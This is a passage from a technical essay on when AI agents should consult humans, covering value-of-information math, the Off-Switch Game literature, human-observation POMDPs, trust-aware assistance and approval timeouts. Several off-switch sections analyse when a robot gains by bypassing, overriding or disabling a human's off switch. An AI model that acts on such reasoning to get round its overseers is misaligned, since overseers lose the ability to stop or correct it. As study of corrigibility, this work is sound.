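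Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should settle goals within the first few actions and ask about inputs in the first half. The evidence for a sharp deadline on goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, where success fell from 0.78 to 0.50, or from 14 to 9 of 18 combinations of model and task. In code repair, learning the goal 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. Some of those repairs took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes timing appear to matter less. In the third benchmark, office work at a simulated company, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and it made no clear difference when they learned the goal.

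The paper also claims that information supplied after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than never getting it. In code repair, however, late information about goals, inputs and constraints was better than none. The clearest support for the claim is the MCP-Atlas result for inputs, where agents scored 0.25 when the information came at 90 percent and 0.33 when it never came, a difference of two or three cases. A late answer can do harm, even though a perfectly rational agent could ignore it. In a budget report, agents that learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands sometimes introduced rounding errors while converting work they would have done better to leave alone.

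In a separate test, instructions encouraged three models to ask a simulated user, who supplied the missing information when asked. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are late for questions about goals, but GPT-5.2's falls within the period when information about inputs still helped. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions, 3 percent compared with 11 percent. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that fewer questions are better.

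### Where the probabilities come from

The value an agent assigns to a question depends on how good it believes deciding now would be and how likely it thinks each answer is. If its prior is wrong, its forecast of the person's answer will be wrong too. An overconfident agent, for example, expects the person to agree and sees little reason to ask.

Leaving out a possibility is worse than giving it the wrong probability. Suppose the coding agent considers two discount rules, but the shop wants a third. Every answer the agent simulates picks one of the two. If both rules lead to nearly the same code, the agent calculates that asking is worth almost nothing, although the developer's real answer would change the code substantially. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent works with five hypotheses at a time, and the same language model proposes them, scores them, writes the questions, simulates the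 replies and judges the resulting answers. A meaning that the model never generates has no effect on any of those steps.

A language model can also make a useless question look valuable. The proof that information is never harmful relied on updated beliefs averaging out to the current one, which Bayes' rule guarantees. Dong and colleagues instead have the model restate its probabilities after each imagined answer, and these may not average out. Suppose the agent is at *p* = 0.9 and imagines two equally likely answers, after which it would be at 0.95 or still at 0.9. It acts in both cases, so the question is worth 0. But acting is worth 7.5 at 0.95 and 5 at 0.9, an average of 6.25, so the calculation gives the question a value of 1.25. Such errors may be one reason the agent overspent when questions cost 0.20. Designers can check for them by comparing the average of the imagined beliefs with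 the current belief.

Dong and colleagues tested the probabilities only in part, by comparing the model's confidence in its top hypothesis with how often that hypothesis was right. The two agreed reasonably well for animals and less well for diseases, where a wrong decision was more serious. This comparison doesn't show whether the probabilities of the other hypotheses were accurate, or whether the model predicted answers well.

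Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide the most direct test of predicted answers. Their agent forecast replies with its own model of the user, while a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. They report that the method still worked when they told the simulated user to be inattentive and left the agent's forecasts unchanged. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases on whether to accept an answer. However, the simulated user's instructions always included the true meaning of the question. A developer may not know which discount rule the shop wants, and an agent that assumes she does will overestimate what her answer is worth.

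## Humans who can be wrong

The developer in the checkout example has so far judged every change correctly. Suppose instead that she errs with probability *e*, whether the change is good or bad, and that her answer is final. The agent is 90 percent sure the change is good, and a check still costs 2. A good change now goes live with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking is worth

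0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 40 − 2 = 7 − 13*e*.

Acting alone is worth 5, so asking is better only when *e* is below 2/13, or about 0.15. The range of probabilities in which asking is the best option also shrinks as she errs more:

| Developer's error rate | Asking is best when *p* is between | Value of asking at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 and 0.95 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 and 0.92 | 5.7 |
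| 0.2 | 0.63 and 0.88 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 and 0.84 | 3.1 |

Once she errs 37.5 percent of the time, a check isn't worth 2 at any probability.

Blocked good changes account for 9 of the 13 in the formula and approved bad ones for 4, because good changes are nine times as common here. Asking is worth 5.2 if the developer blocks one good change in five but never approves a bad one, and 6.2 if the developer approves one bad change in five but never blocks a good one. At *p* = 0.5 the order reverses, and asking is worth less with the developer who approves bad changes.

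If a developer approves everything, asking her is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 3. The agent makes the same changes it would have made alone, and the result is worth 2 less because it asked. She is still right about nine changes in ten. A reviewer who errs one time in ten on good and bad changes alike is also right nine times in ten, but asking that reviewer is worth 5.7. An agent therefore needs separate error rates for good and bad changes, because overall accuracy can't distinguish these two people.

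### Binding answers and answers as evidence

The formula assumes that the agent must follow the answer. If the agent instead treats the answer as evidence, a "no" lowers the probability that the change is good, and the agent still acts if that probability stays above 0.8. With *e* = 0.2, a "no" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.69, so the agent stops. With *e* = 0.4, it falls only to 0.86, so the agent overrides her. After a "no", acting and stopping have equal expected value when 0.9 × *e* × 10 = 0.1 × (1 − *e*) × 40, which gives *e* = 4/13, or about 0.31.

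If asking is free, a binding answer is worth 9 − 13*e*, which drops to 5, the value of acting alone, at the same 4/13. The two thresholds match because an agent that would override her "no" goes ahead whatever she says, so her answer adds no value.

The distinction between obeying the developer and treating her answer as evidence matters when the agent has to ask for some other reason, such as a company rule that a person must approve every change. With *e* = 0.4 and free checks, obeying her is worth 3.8 and treating her answer as evidence is worth 5. As in the earlier discount-rule example, overconfidence can reverse the ranking. If the agent put the probability that a change is good at 98 percent when it was really 90, and the developer erred one time in ten, the agent would override her and do 2.7 worse per change than by obeying.

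People also suggest an action, such as "roll it back", without explaining what they know. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* treats a suggested action as an observation about the hidden state. It assumes that the person and the agent share an objective, so the agent can use its own policy to estimate which states would lead someone to suggest that action. In simulations, this method did better than naively following suggestions and still worked when some suggestions were poor.

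### The Off-Switch Game

A "no" matters most when it is an order to shut down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed when a robot has a reason to let a human switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent it, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Their robot instead tries to maximize the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It moves first, and has three options:

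- *a*: act at once, bypassing the human. The human receives utility U_a, which she knows and the robot does not.
- w(*a*): announce the action and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, for U_a, or switches the robot off, for 0.
- *s*: switch itself off, for 0.

Let π(U_a) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

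Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0).

A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U_a is at least 0. The robot loses nothing by waiting, because she only stops actions that would have harmed her. Δ is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U_a being positive and some to its being negative, however confident it is that the action is good. For the checkout change, Δ is the smaller of 0.9 × 10 and 0.1 × 40, which is 4. This is the value of the information from the developer's perfect check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative value.

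The robot gains from waiting only if it is uncertain about U_a and the human's choice depends on U_a. If the human's choice doesn't depend on U_a, as with the developer who approves everything, waiting is worth a weighted average of U_a and 0, which is never more than the better of the two. If the robot is certain of U_a, it gains nothing by waiting for a rational human and loses by waiting for one who might make a mistake. For example, a robot sure that an action is worth 10 loses 0.5 on average by showing it to someone who blocks good actions one time in twenty.

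### How the incentive weakens

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

They model the cases in between with a human who errs more often when less is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, such a developer would block 27 percent of the good checkout changes, which gain 10, but approve only 2 percent of the bad ones, which lose 40. If asking were free, it would be worth about 6.5, even though she would be wrong about a quarter of the time. If she erred a quarter of the time regardless of the stakes, it would be worth 5.75.

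For a robot whose belief about U_a is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive separates into two terms:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how fast the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's overruling is not random, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

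The checkout change has a mean value of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. The table replaces it with a bell curve of that mean, and gives the human either perfect judgment or random misjudgments of the action's value with a standard deviation of 20:

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Δ, human judges perfectly | Δ, human misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −1.6 |

The same fallible human is worth consulting for the less certain robot, while the more certain one should act without her.

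Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a version of the game in which the robot gets a noisy signal of the human's preference. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot achieved the most for the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about U_a some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn, and then decide for itself.

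The assumption that people rarely err when much is at stake is doubtful for an agent's work. A change that leaks customers' card numbers is very harmful but can look harmless in a review. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both this assumption and the bell curve. In its model, the human picks the better option with some probability, which may differ between good and bad actions. The paper proves that the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of good actions and of bad ones, and the human's reliability on each. With the checkout numbers and an error rate of *e* on both good and bad actions, waiting is worth 9 − 13*e*, and the robot should bypass the human once *e* is above 4/13.

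Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who sometimes deliberately picks the worse option is an artificial model of error, and that the robot in the 2017 version never learns what the human prefers. In their version, the human first sends the robot some of her choices, for example between two risottos that differ only in the amount of butter. The robot estimates her utility from these choices, then implements a new recipe, keeps the old one or defers to her. Her errors come from random noise, so she mostly confuses options she values almost equally.

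"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot uncertain about a human's utility should always defer to her if she is rational. If she makes errors and the robot is certain of her utility, deferring is never optimal. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, the best choice depends on how error-prone she is and how uncertain the robot is. A robot that is certain of a rational human's utility is indifferent between deferring and acting on its own, so adding any cost for messages means it never defers.

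Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Three that kept some measure of uncertainty did defer, and differed little from one another. The first result follows from the proof, so it adds no independent support, but the second suggests that a rough estimate of uncertainty may be enough. They conclude that AI systems built without an estimate of uncertainty risk disabling their own off switches. This conclusion is stronger than the model warrants for most handovers, because the game treats going ahead without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, whereas a coding agent that publishes a change without asking can still be stopped.

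### People as costly observers

These games contain one question and one decision. On a longer task, an agent can ask several questions and also gather information itself, and a POMDP can represent both as ways of observing a hidden state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) illustrates this with a standard puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. It can open a door or, at a penalty of 1, listen, which gives the tiger's correct position 85 percent of the time. After listening once, opening the door more likely to hide the treasure has an expected reward of −6.5. After two results that agree, the agent is 97 percent sure and the expected reward is 6.7, so it should listen at least twice.

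Asking a person, like listening, has a cost, leaves the state unchanged, and returns a report that may be wrong. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes the Oracular POMDP, in which the human's report is always right, so the robot can learn the exact state at a fixed cost. The rest of the policy comes from QMDP, an approximation that chooses actions as if the state would become visible after one more step. QMDP alone never accepts a cost to get information, because it assumes the information is about to arrive anyway. Adding the oracle gives the robot a reason to ask and keeps the calculation manageable.

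Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replaced the oracle with the people who happen to be around a robot. Their model, the Human Observation Provider POMDP (HOP-POMDP), gives each person an availability, the chance of answering at all, and an accuracy, the chance that the answer is right. The paper also includes a method for learning both while the robot works.

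In the checkout example at *p* = 0.9, an answer from a developer who errs one time in ten is worth 4 − 1.3 = 2.7 before subtracting its cost of 2. If she answers only 60 percent of the time, the question is worth 0.6 × 2.7 = 1.62. If an unanswered question costs as much as an answered one, the agent should not ask, because 1.62 is less than 2. If an unanswered question costs nothing, asking has a net value of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the agent should ask.

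These models usually treat errors as independent, as the puzzle does with repeated listening, but a person's errors often are not. Suppose the agent is 90 percent confident in the change and asks a developer who errs one time in five. Her first approval raises its confidence to 97.3 percent. A second approval would raise it to 99.3 percent if her errors were independent, but it adds nothing if she has misread the question and would give the same answer however often the agent asked. An agent that ignores this can become very sure of a mistake by asking the same person again.

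### When the agent has the wrong model of the person

Burks and colleagues point out that in both kinds of POMDP the robot can ask only about its own location. Their system, Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing (HARPS), lets a robot ask about other things. In simulation, a drone has ten minutes to catch a target that moves by road or on foot through an area one kilometer square. A human watches camera feeds and draws labeled regions on a map, such as "Farm", so the drone can ask whether the target is north of the farm. The drone's reward is 100 for a catch, minus 1 for each question. The planner assumes that the human's accuracy and availability are fixed and known in advance.

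With a simulated human who was 90 percent accurate and 90 percent available, the drone caught the target in 82 percent of 250 runs, compared with 63 percent without a human. Burks and colleagues also varied the human's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed, setting each to 30, 50, 70, 90 and 95 percent and running every combination 50 times. More accurate humans helped more. A human who was right half the time did not help significantly, because answers to yes-or-no questions are then no better than coin flips. A human who was right 30 percent of the time still gave useful information, because the drone could treat each answer as evidence for the opposite one.

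The drone's assumption about the human's accuracy had no clearly significant effect, although the drone did slightly better when it underestimated her than when it overestimated her. With 50 runs per combination, chance alone can shift a catch rate by more than ten percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result may also depend on the low penalty of 1 point per question, since a drone that can ask again and check the answer with its own camera can recover from a wrong answer.

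The checkout agent asks once and can't check the answer, so it loses more by misjudging the developer's error rate. If she errs 30 percent of the time and the agent assumes 10, it asks and gets 3.1 on average instead of the 5 it would get by acting alone. If she errs 10 percent of the time and the agent assumes 30, it acts alone and gets 5 instead of 5.7. Underestimating her reliability is again the smaller mistake, though it could be the larger one if *p* were lower or the possible loss were worse.

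Burks and colleagues also tested HARPS with 36 people, who each played three versions with a 15-minute limit. The drone caught the target in 78 percent of runs when people could only answer its questions, 89 percent when they could only volunteer information, and 97 percent when they could do both. Without human help, it caught the target in 19 of 40 runs. People answered 57 percent of the questions on average. Those who gave more accurate information tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only about a tenth of the variation in capture time, and availability was not clearly related to performance.

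Some of the errors were useful. One participant reported the target in the wrong region, but the answer drew the drone in roughly the right direction and its later questions narrowed the search. Another lied to steer the drone away from a town it kept returning to. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human in their game gains nothing by lying, because the robot has the same goal as she does and makes the best use of what she tells it. This participant had the same goal as the drone but thought it was searching badly, and lied to take control. A model that treats human error as random noise at a fixed rate cannot represent such answers.

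### When asking changes the person

In all of these models, asking a question doesn't change how the person behaves later. But repeated requests can tire people and change how much they trust the agent. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) models the supervisor's trust, either high or low, as the hidden state of a POMDP. A simulated robot arm takes objects from grocery shelves while a supervisor watches. For each object, the robot either tries alone or asks the supervisor to collect it by remote control. If it tries alone, the supervisor can interrupt and take over. The team's reward is 3 when the robot collects an object by itself, 1 when it asks, 0 when the supervisor interrupts and −4 when the robot fails.

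The robot succeeds 97 percent of the time on easy objects and 75 percent on hard ones, which are behind an obstacle. Left alone on a hard object, it earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average, more than the 1 for asking. Interrupting it therefore reduces the team's reward by 1.25 on average. This is the kind of human error that matters in the Off-Switch Game, and how often people make it depends on the robot's past performance.

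Mangalindan and colleagues estimated the model using data from 33 students, who each supervised 71 attempts while the robot asked for help at random. On hard objects, supervisors let the robot proceed 94 percent of the time when their trust was high and 43 percent when it was low. A failure on an easy object moved high trust to low with probability 0.71, and a failure on a hard one with probability 0.33. A success on a hard object moved low trust back to high with probability 0.64, while a success on an easy one had no effect on low trust.

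Asking for help on a hard object restored low trust with probability 0.13. The paper suggests that supervisors may see such a request as a sign of caution. But the estimated uncertainty, 0.17, is larger than the effect, so the data don't establish that asking repairs trust.

Under the policy computed from this model, the robot never asks about easy objects, and asks about hard ones only when the probability of high trust, *b*, is below about 0.73. Considering only the next reward gives nearly the same threshold. The robot's expected reward for trying is 1.25 × (0.94*b* + 0.43(1 − *b*)), which equals 1 at *b* ≈ 0.73. The benefit of winning trust back therefore hardly affects the decision. The robot asks mainly because a distrustful supervisor would probably interrupt anyway.

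In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this policy and with one that ignored trust. Under the second policy, the robot never asked, because trying a hard object was worth 1.02 averaged over all supervisors, barely more than 1. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it, and people reported more trust in the robot after working with the trust-aware policy. The model predicts an advantage for that policy, but a smaller one. Even with a supervisor whose trust stayed high throughout, the model's expected score is about 79 over the 40 attempts, so part of the 15-point difference was probably luck in how often the robot succeeded.

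## Humans who are slow or absent

In the last two sections, the developer answered as soon as the agent asked, if she answered at all. When she takes minutes or hours, the value of asking also depends on when her answer arrives and what the delay costs. The model of Scerri and colleagues covers both, using four quantities:

- EQ_e(*t*) is the expected quality of decider *e*'s decision at time *t*. It can change as the decider learns more or the facts become out of date.
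- P(*t*) is the response-time distribution, and F(*t*) is the probability of an answer by time *t*.
- W(*t*) is the wait cost by time *t*, which stops growing at the deadline.
- A schedule change moves the clock back by *v* minutes for a price *d*.

Scerri and colleagues write strategies as strings of letters. A means that the agent decides, and H means that it hands the decision to the human and waits. H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then returns the decision to the agent. The expected utilities are:

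- A: EQ_A(0) − W(0)
- H: ∫ P(*t*) × [EQ_H(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*, over all *t* from 0
- H(*T*)A: ∫ P(*t*) × [EQ_H(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*, from 0 to *T*, plus (1 − F(*T*)) × [EQ_A(*T*) − W(*T*)]

The last formula averages over the times at which the human might answer before *T*, then adds the case in which she has not answered by *T* and the agent decides after incurring the full loss from waiting. It assumes that the agent can decide instantly.

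### A human who always answers in the end

The checkout change is again 90 percent likely to be good. Acting alone is worth 5 and a perfect decision by the developer is worth 9, so handing over gains 4 before any deductions. Suppose there is no deduction for notifying her, each minute of waiting deducts 0.3, and she takes 5 minutes on average to answer. Suppose also that her response time is memoryless, meaning the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited.

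The expected wait cost is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so handing over and waiting is worth 2.5 more than acting alone. If the agent takes the decision back after *T* minutes, it gets an answer with probability 1 − e^(−*T*/5), and its average wait shrinks in the same proportion. The advantage becomes

2.5 × (1 − e^(−*T*/5)),

which is 1.58 for a five-minute limit and 2.16 for a ten-minute one. It keeps rising toward 2.5, so every timeout does worse than no timeout.

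If the developer took 15 minutes on average, the expected wait cost would be 4.5, more than the gain of 4. The factor of 2.5 would become −0.5, and the best limit would be zero minutes. With memoryless responses and a constant wait cost per minute, the agent should therefore wait as long as it takes if the average response time is below 4/0.3, or about 13 minutes, and not ask if it is above that.

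### When to take control back

Under Scerri and colleagues' first lemma, an agent should plan to take a decision back from a human if, at some moment, the further wait cost it expects is greater than the difference between the human's decision quality and its own. The paper's formula gives this result only if its response probabilities are conditional on the human not having responded by that moment. In the example, the expected further wait cost is always 1.5, which is less than the quality difference of 4, so the agent should never take the decision back.

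This changes if the cost per minute of waiting rises over time. Suppose it starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 every minute. The chance of an answer is still about 0.2 per minute, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per minute. The cost reaches 0.8 after ten minutes, and the agent should then decide for itself. This plan is worth 1.42 more than acting at once, compared with 1.25 for waiting without a limit.

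The lemma can be used to determine whether to take control back, but not when. In this example its condition holds from just after five minutes, when deciding immediately becomes better than waiting forever. But waiting until the tenth minute and then deciding is better than either.

Scerri and colleagues mostly assume that wait costs grow exponentially. If the developer takes 5 minutes on average to respond and the wait cost grows by more than about 22 percent a minute, only the deadline limits the expected cost of waiting indefinitely. The effect is large in their example of a small meeting whose attendee is in the office, where the calculated value is 14.8 if the agent decides, 41.9 if it asks and later takes the decision back, and −277 if it asks and waits indefinitely.

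### Silence as evidence of absence

The developer may also have left for the day, as in the earlier POMDP example. Suppose the probability of this is 0.3, and that if she has left, she will never see the question. Otherwise she answers as before, after 5 minutes on average. The wait cost is again a constant 0.3 a minute.

After *t* minutes of silence, the probability that she is present is

0.7 × e^(−*t*/5) / (0.7 × e^(−*t*/5) + 0.3).

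Suppose an agent has asked a human to decide and believes with probability 0.7 that the human is available. If an available human's reply time is exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes, this probability falls to 0.46 after five minutes without a reply. Another minute of waiting gains 0.8 times the probability and loses 0.3 through delay, so waiting is worthwhile only while the probability is above 0.375. It reaches that value after about 6.8 minutes, when the agent should take the decision back.

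The table gives the advantage of asking over acting at once, for different timeouts:

| Agent takes the decision back after | Developer always answers eventually | Developer is absent with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 5 minutes | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| 6.8 minutes | 1.86 | 0.69 |
| 10 minutes | 2.16 | 0.61 |
| 20 minutes | 2.45 | −0.08 |
| 30 minutes | 2.49 | −0.95 |

Setting the timeout a few minutes off makes little difference, since any timeout between 5 and 10 minutes comes within 0.08 of the best. But having no timeout is a serious mistake, because an agent waiting for an absent person loses 0.3 a minute until the deadline.

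For a chance of absence *a*, a gain *g* from the human's decision, a wait cost *c* per minute and an average response time *m*, the best timeout is

*T* = *m* × ln[ ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × (*g*/(*cm*) − 1) ].

If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the agent should not ask. Even a 1 percent chance that the human is absent limits the wait to about 26 minutes. A 10 percent chance limits it to 13.5 minutes, and a 50 percent chance to 2.6 minutes. Above 62.5 percent, the agent should act without asking.

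The formula assumes that an answer becomes less likely as the silence continues, but sometimes it becomes more likely. Suppose the agent can see from a calendar that the developer is in a meeting for another five minutes, and she takes five minutes on average to answer once it ends. Waiting without a limit loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 to delay and gains 4. A five-minute timeout loses 1.5 and gains nothing, because it expires just as she becomes available. An agent that compares only the next minute's gain and loss would also give up too early here, so it has to compare the total gain with the expected loss over the whole wait.

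### Why a fixed timeout fails

Many programs use one timeout for every question, but the right limit varies with how much the human's decision would help, how much is lost by waiting, and how quickly the person answers through the channel used.

The best time limit depends on how much better the human's decision is than the agent's. If the developer's decision on a change to the payment code is worth 40 more than the agent's, and nothing else differs, the best limit is 20.5 minutes. That limit is worth 24.7, compared with 19.4 for a limit of 6.8 minutes. If her decision is worth only 4 more, a 20.5-minute limit makes asking slightly worse than not asking. If it is worth only 2 more, no limit makes asking worthwhile.

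The best timeout grows much more slowly than the gain from an answer. Another tenfold increase in the gain, to 400, adds only about 11.5 minutes, because by then the developer is almost certainly absent and a larger gain doesn't make her more likely to answer.

Response times vary even more than the stakes did in these examples. Scerri and colleagues estimated that their users took an average of 5 minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to present at a research meeting. If response times are exponentially distributed, an agent that waits five minutes gets an answer 63 percent of the time in the office, 8 percent of the time on the handheld, and about once in 600 attempts for the presentation. In the last two cases, the agent usually interrupts someone and then decides by itself.

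An early version of their office assistant used this rule, H(5)A, and a timeout once caused it to cancel the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Their model accounts for such failures. In it, the rule does well when the agent's decision is about as good as the human's, and very badly when the human's is ten times better. They add that a single strategy can be enough where the stakes, the harm from waiting and the response times stay much the same from one decision to the next.

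### Buying time

Instead of waiting or taking the decision back, the agent can sometimes postpone the moment at which waiting becomes expensive. Suppose it postpones at time Δ, which moves the clock back by *v* minutes for a price *d*. By then the wait has cost W(Δ). The clock now reads Δ − *v*, and when someone decides at a later time *t* it reads *t* − *v*. The additional wait therefore costs W(*t* − *v*) − W(Δ − *v*), and the utility of a decision by the human at time *t* is

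EQ_H(*t*) − W(Δ) − [W(*t* − *v*) − W(Δ − *v*)] − *d*.

The equations in Scerri and colleagues' table match this, but their running text reverses the signs of the two bracketed terms, which would make the utility rise the longer everyone waited.

If the wait cost per minute is constant, a postponement doesn't reduce the cost of the additional wait, so the agent incurs *d* for no benefit. A postponement helps only if it makes the wait cost per minute lower than it would otherwise have been. By the second lemma, adding a postponement to a strategy is worthwhile when it lowers the expected wait cost by more than *d*.

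Suppose the checkout change is part of a release that several teams share. Waiting costs nothing until the release is due and 0.3 a minute after that. The release is due now, and the agent can postpone it by 15 minutes. The developer always answers eventually. The value of postponing, before subtracting its price, depends on how quickly she does:

| Average response time | Best plan without postponing | Value of a 15-minute postponement |
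|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Ask and wait | 0.30 |
| 5 minutes | Ask and wait | 1.43 |
| 15 minutes | Act alone | 2.53 |
| 60 minutes | Act alone | 0.88 |

If postponing costs 1, it is worthwhile when the developer's response time is 5 or 15 minutes, but not when it is 1 or 60. A fast developer would have answered before the delay did much harm, and a slow one will probably not answer within the extra 15 minutes either. Scerri and colleagues find the same pattern with exponential wait costs.

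Once the 15 minutes are over, an agent with no answer is in the same position as before, so a second postponement is worth as much as the first. With a developer who takes 5 minutes on average and a constant penalty of 1 per postponement, the agent should postpone every time the release comes due. In practice the penalty rises, because people resent the third delay more than the first. If the penalty starts at 0.5 and doubles each time, the agent should postpone at most twice, since the third postponement would carry a penalty of 2 and is worth only 1.43. The third lemma follows from varying how fast the penalty rises. For every number K, some combination of wait penalties, response times and decision qualities makes exactly K postponements optimal.

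An agent also has to plan its postponements together. If every postponement carries a penalty of 0.5 whatever its length, delaying by 15 minutes at a time is worth 3.47 more than acting alone, but delaying by five minutes at a time is worth only 3.21 more because the agent incurs the penalty more often.

The lemmas show that longer strategies are not always better. Scerri and colleagues tested how often they are by generating random groups of 3 to 25 deciders, with one agent that could always decide instantly but less well than the others. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. When waiting did little harm, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decider and wait. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually to give that decider a short time to respond and then take the decision back. Longer strategies were common only when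 the harm from waiting was moderate, and the best strategy usually had fewer than eight actions. The 70 percent figure depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew their random values, so it is evidence that complex strategies are often useful, but not an estimate of how often a real agent would need one.

### What to do when time runs out

A timeout also needs a rule for what the agent does when it expires. The calculations above assume that the agent takes its best remaining option, which for the checkout change is to act, worth 5. If a bad change lost 400 instead of 40, acting would be worth −31, so the best option without the developer would be to stop. Her decision would then be worth 9 more than the agent's own, and the agent should wait up to 12.3 minutes for it before dropping the change.

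Software for language-model agents usually has a more rigid rule. In *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording and controlling what agents do, an action counts as rejected if no person approves it within the time limit, and the agent loses a fifth of the budget reserved for it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each approval request a deadline, after which a safe default defined by the organization's policy applies. Such a policy could set different defaults for different stakes.

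Rejecting a request on timeout loses a lot of value when the agent is usually right. With the original stakes and a 30 percent chance that the developer is absent, asking and then stopping if she doesn't reply is worth at most 3.7, while asking and then acting if she doesn't reply is worth 5.7. Acting without asking is worth 5. But if the true chance that the change is good were 70 percent instead of 90, acting on silence would lose 5 on average, and stopping would be the better default. If the agent acts by default, a request sent at midnight also goes through unread, which defeats the purpose of requiring approval.

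*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines the programs that run language-model agents and connect them to tools. Four of the five it tested waited for approval with no time limit. The paper objects to automatic rejection because it answers on the person's behalf, and it recommends that a request stay open while the program runs. The agent's work can stall as a result. If delay loses 0.3 a minute, an eight-hour wait for a developer who has gone home loses 144, while her answer was worth 4.

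The paper also considers sending one reminder. Suppose the 30 percent chance that the developer is absent is instead the chance that she missed the notification, and that a reminder would reach her half the time. After 6.8 minutes of silence, the reminder would raise the probability that she has seen the question from 0.375 to 0.69. The agent should then wait up to another 6.5 minutes. Sending the reminder is worth about 0.64 in this case, but nothing if she has left the building.

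The agent can also ask someone else. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for organizing groups of agents, a question stays open after its time limit expires, and the matter goes to the responsible agent's superior. The superior can seek clarification, give the work to another agent or remove the need for the answer. Before an agent starts to wait, the system checks that the recipient isn't waiting for that agent's work, since then neither would finish.

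In the checkout example, suppose a second developer is just as reliable as the first and just as likely to be absent, independently of the first. The agent should then move on to her after 5.2 minutes instead of 6.8, because it loses less by giving up on the first developer. The plan is worth 1.04 more than acting alone, compared with 0.69 with one developer. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) applied this idea in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* to a few people supervising many drones. A small program carried each decision around the group until it obtained a person's input or made the decision itself.

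While an agent waits for a person to decide, it can take a holding action that limits the damage. A car whose driver doesn't respond might pull over. A coding agent can leave the old checkout page live and do other work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes this arrangement for business software, in which the agent receives a reference number for its pending request and an estimated waiting time, continues with other tasks, and gets a message when the person decides.

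If the holding action cuts the loss per minute of waiting from 0.3 to 0.05, the best timeout rises from 6.8 to about 18 minutes, and the value of asking rises from 0.69 to 2.28. The agent should therefore accept a loss of up to 1.59 to take the holding action when it asks. If it saves the action until 6.8 minutes have passed without a reply, it should accept a loss of at most 0.91, because by then the developer has probably gone.

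The longer a question stays open, the less likely the answer is to fit the situation. The model represents this as a decline in the human's decision quality over time. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the whole request and resumes from that point after approval, so the action that runs is the one the person saw. *Right to History* checks permissions for the approved action again, because they may have changed during the wait. Neither procedure would detect that a colleague had rewritten the checkout page during that time.

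The agent must also handle answers that arrive after it has taken the decision back. At the 6.8-minute limit, there is still a 37.5 percent chance that the developer is present and about to reply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that when someone stops the agent, the program withdraw every open request and refuse later answers. The same rule makes sense when the agent takes a decision back, because otherwise the developer could approve a change that the agent has already dropped or reject one that is already live.

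## The Electric Elves: a handover model in daily use

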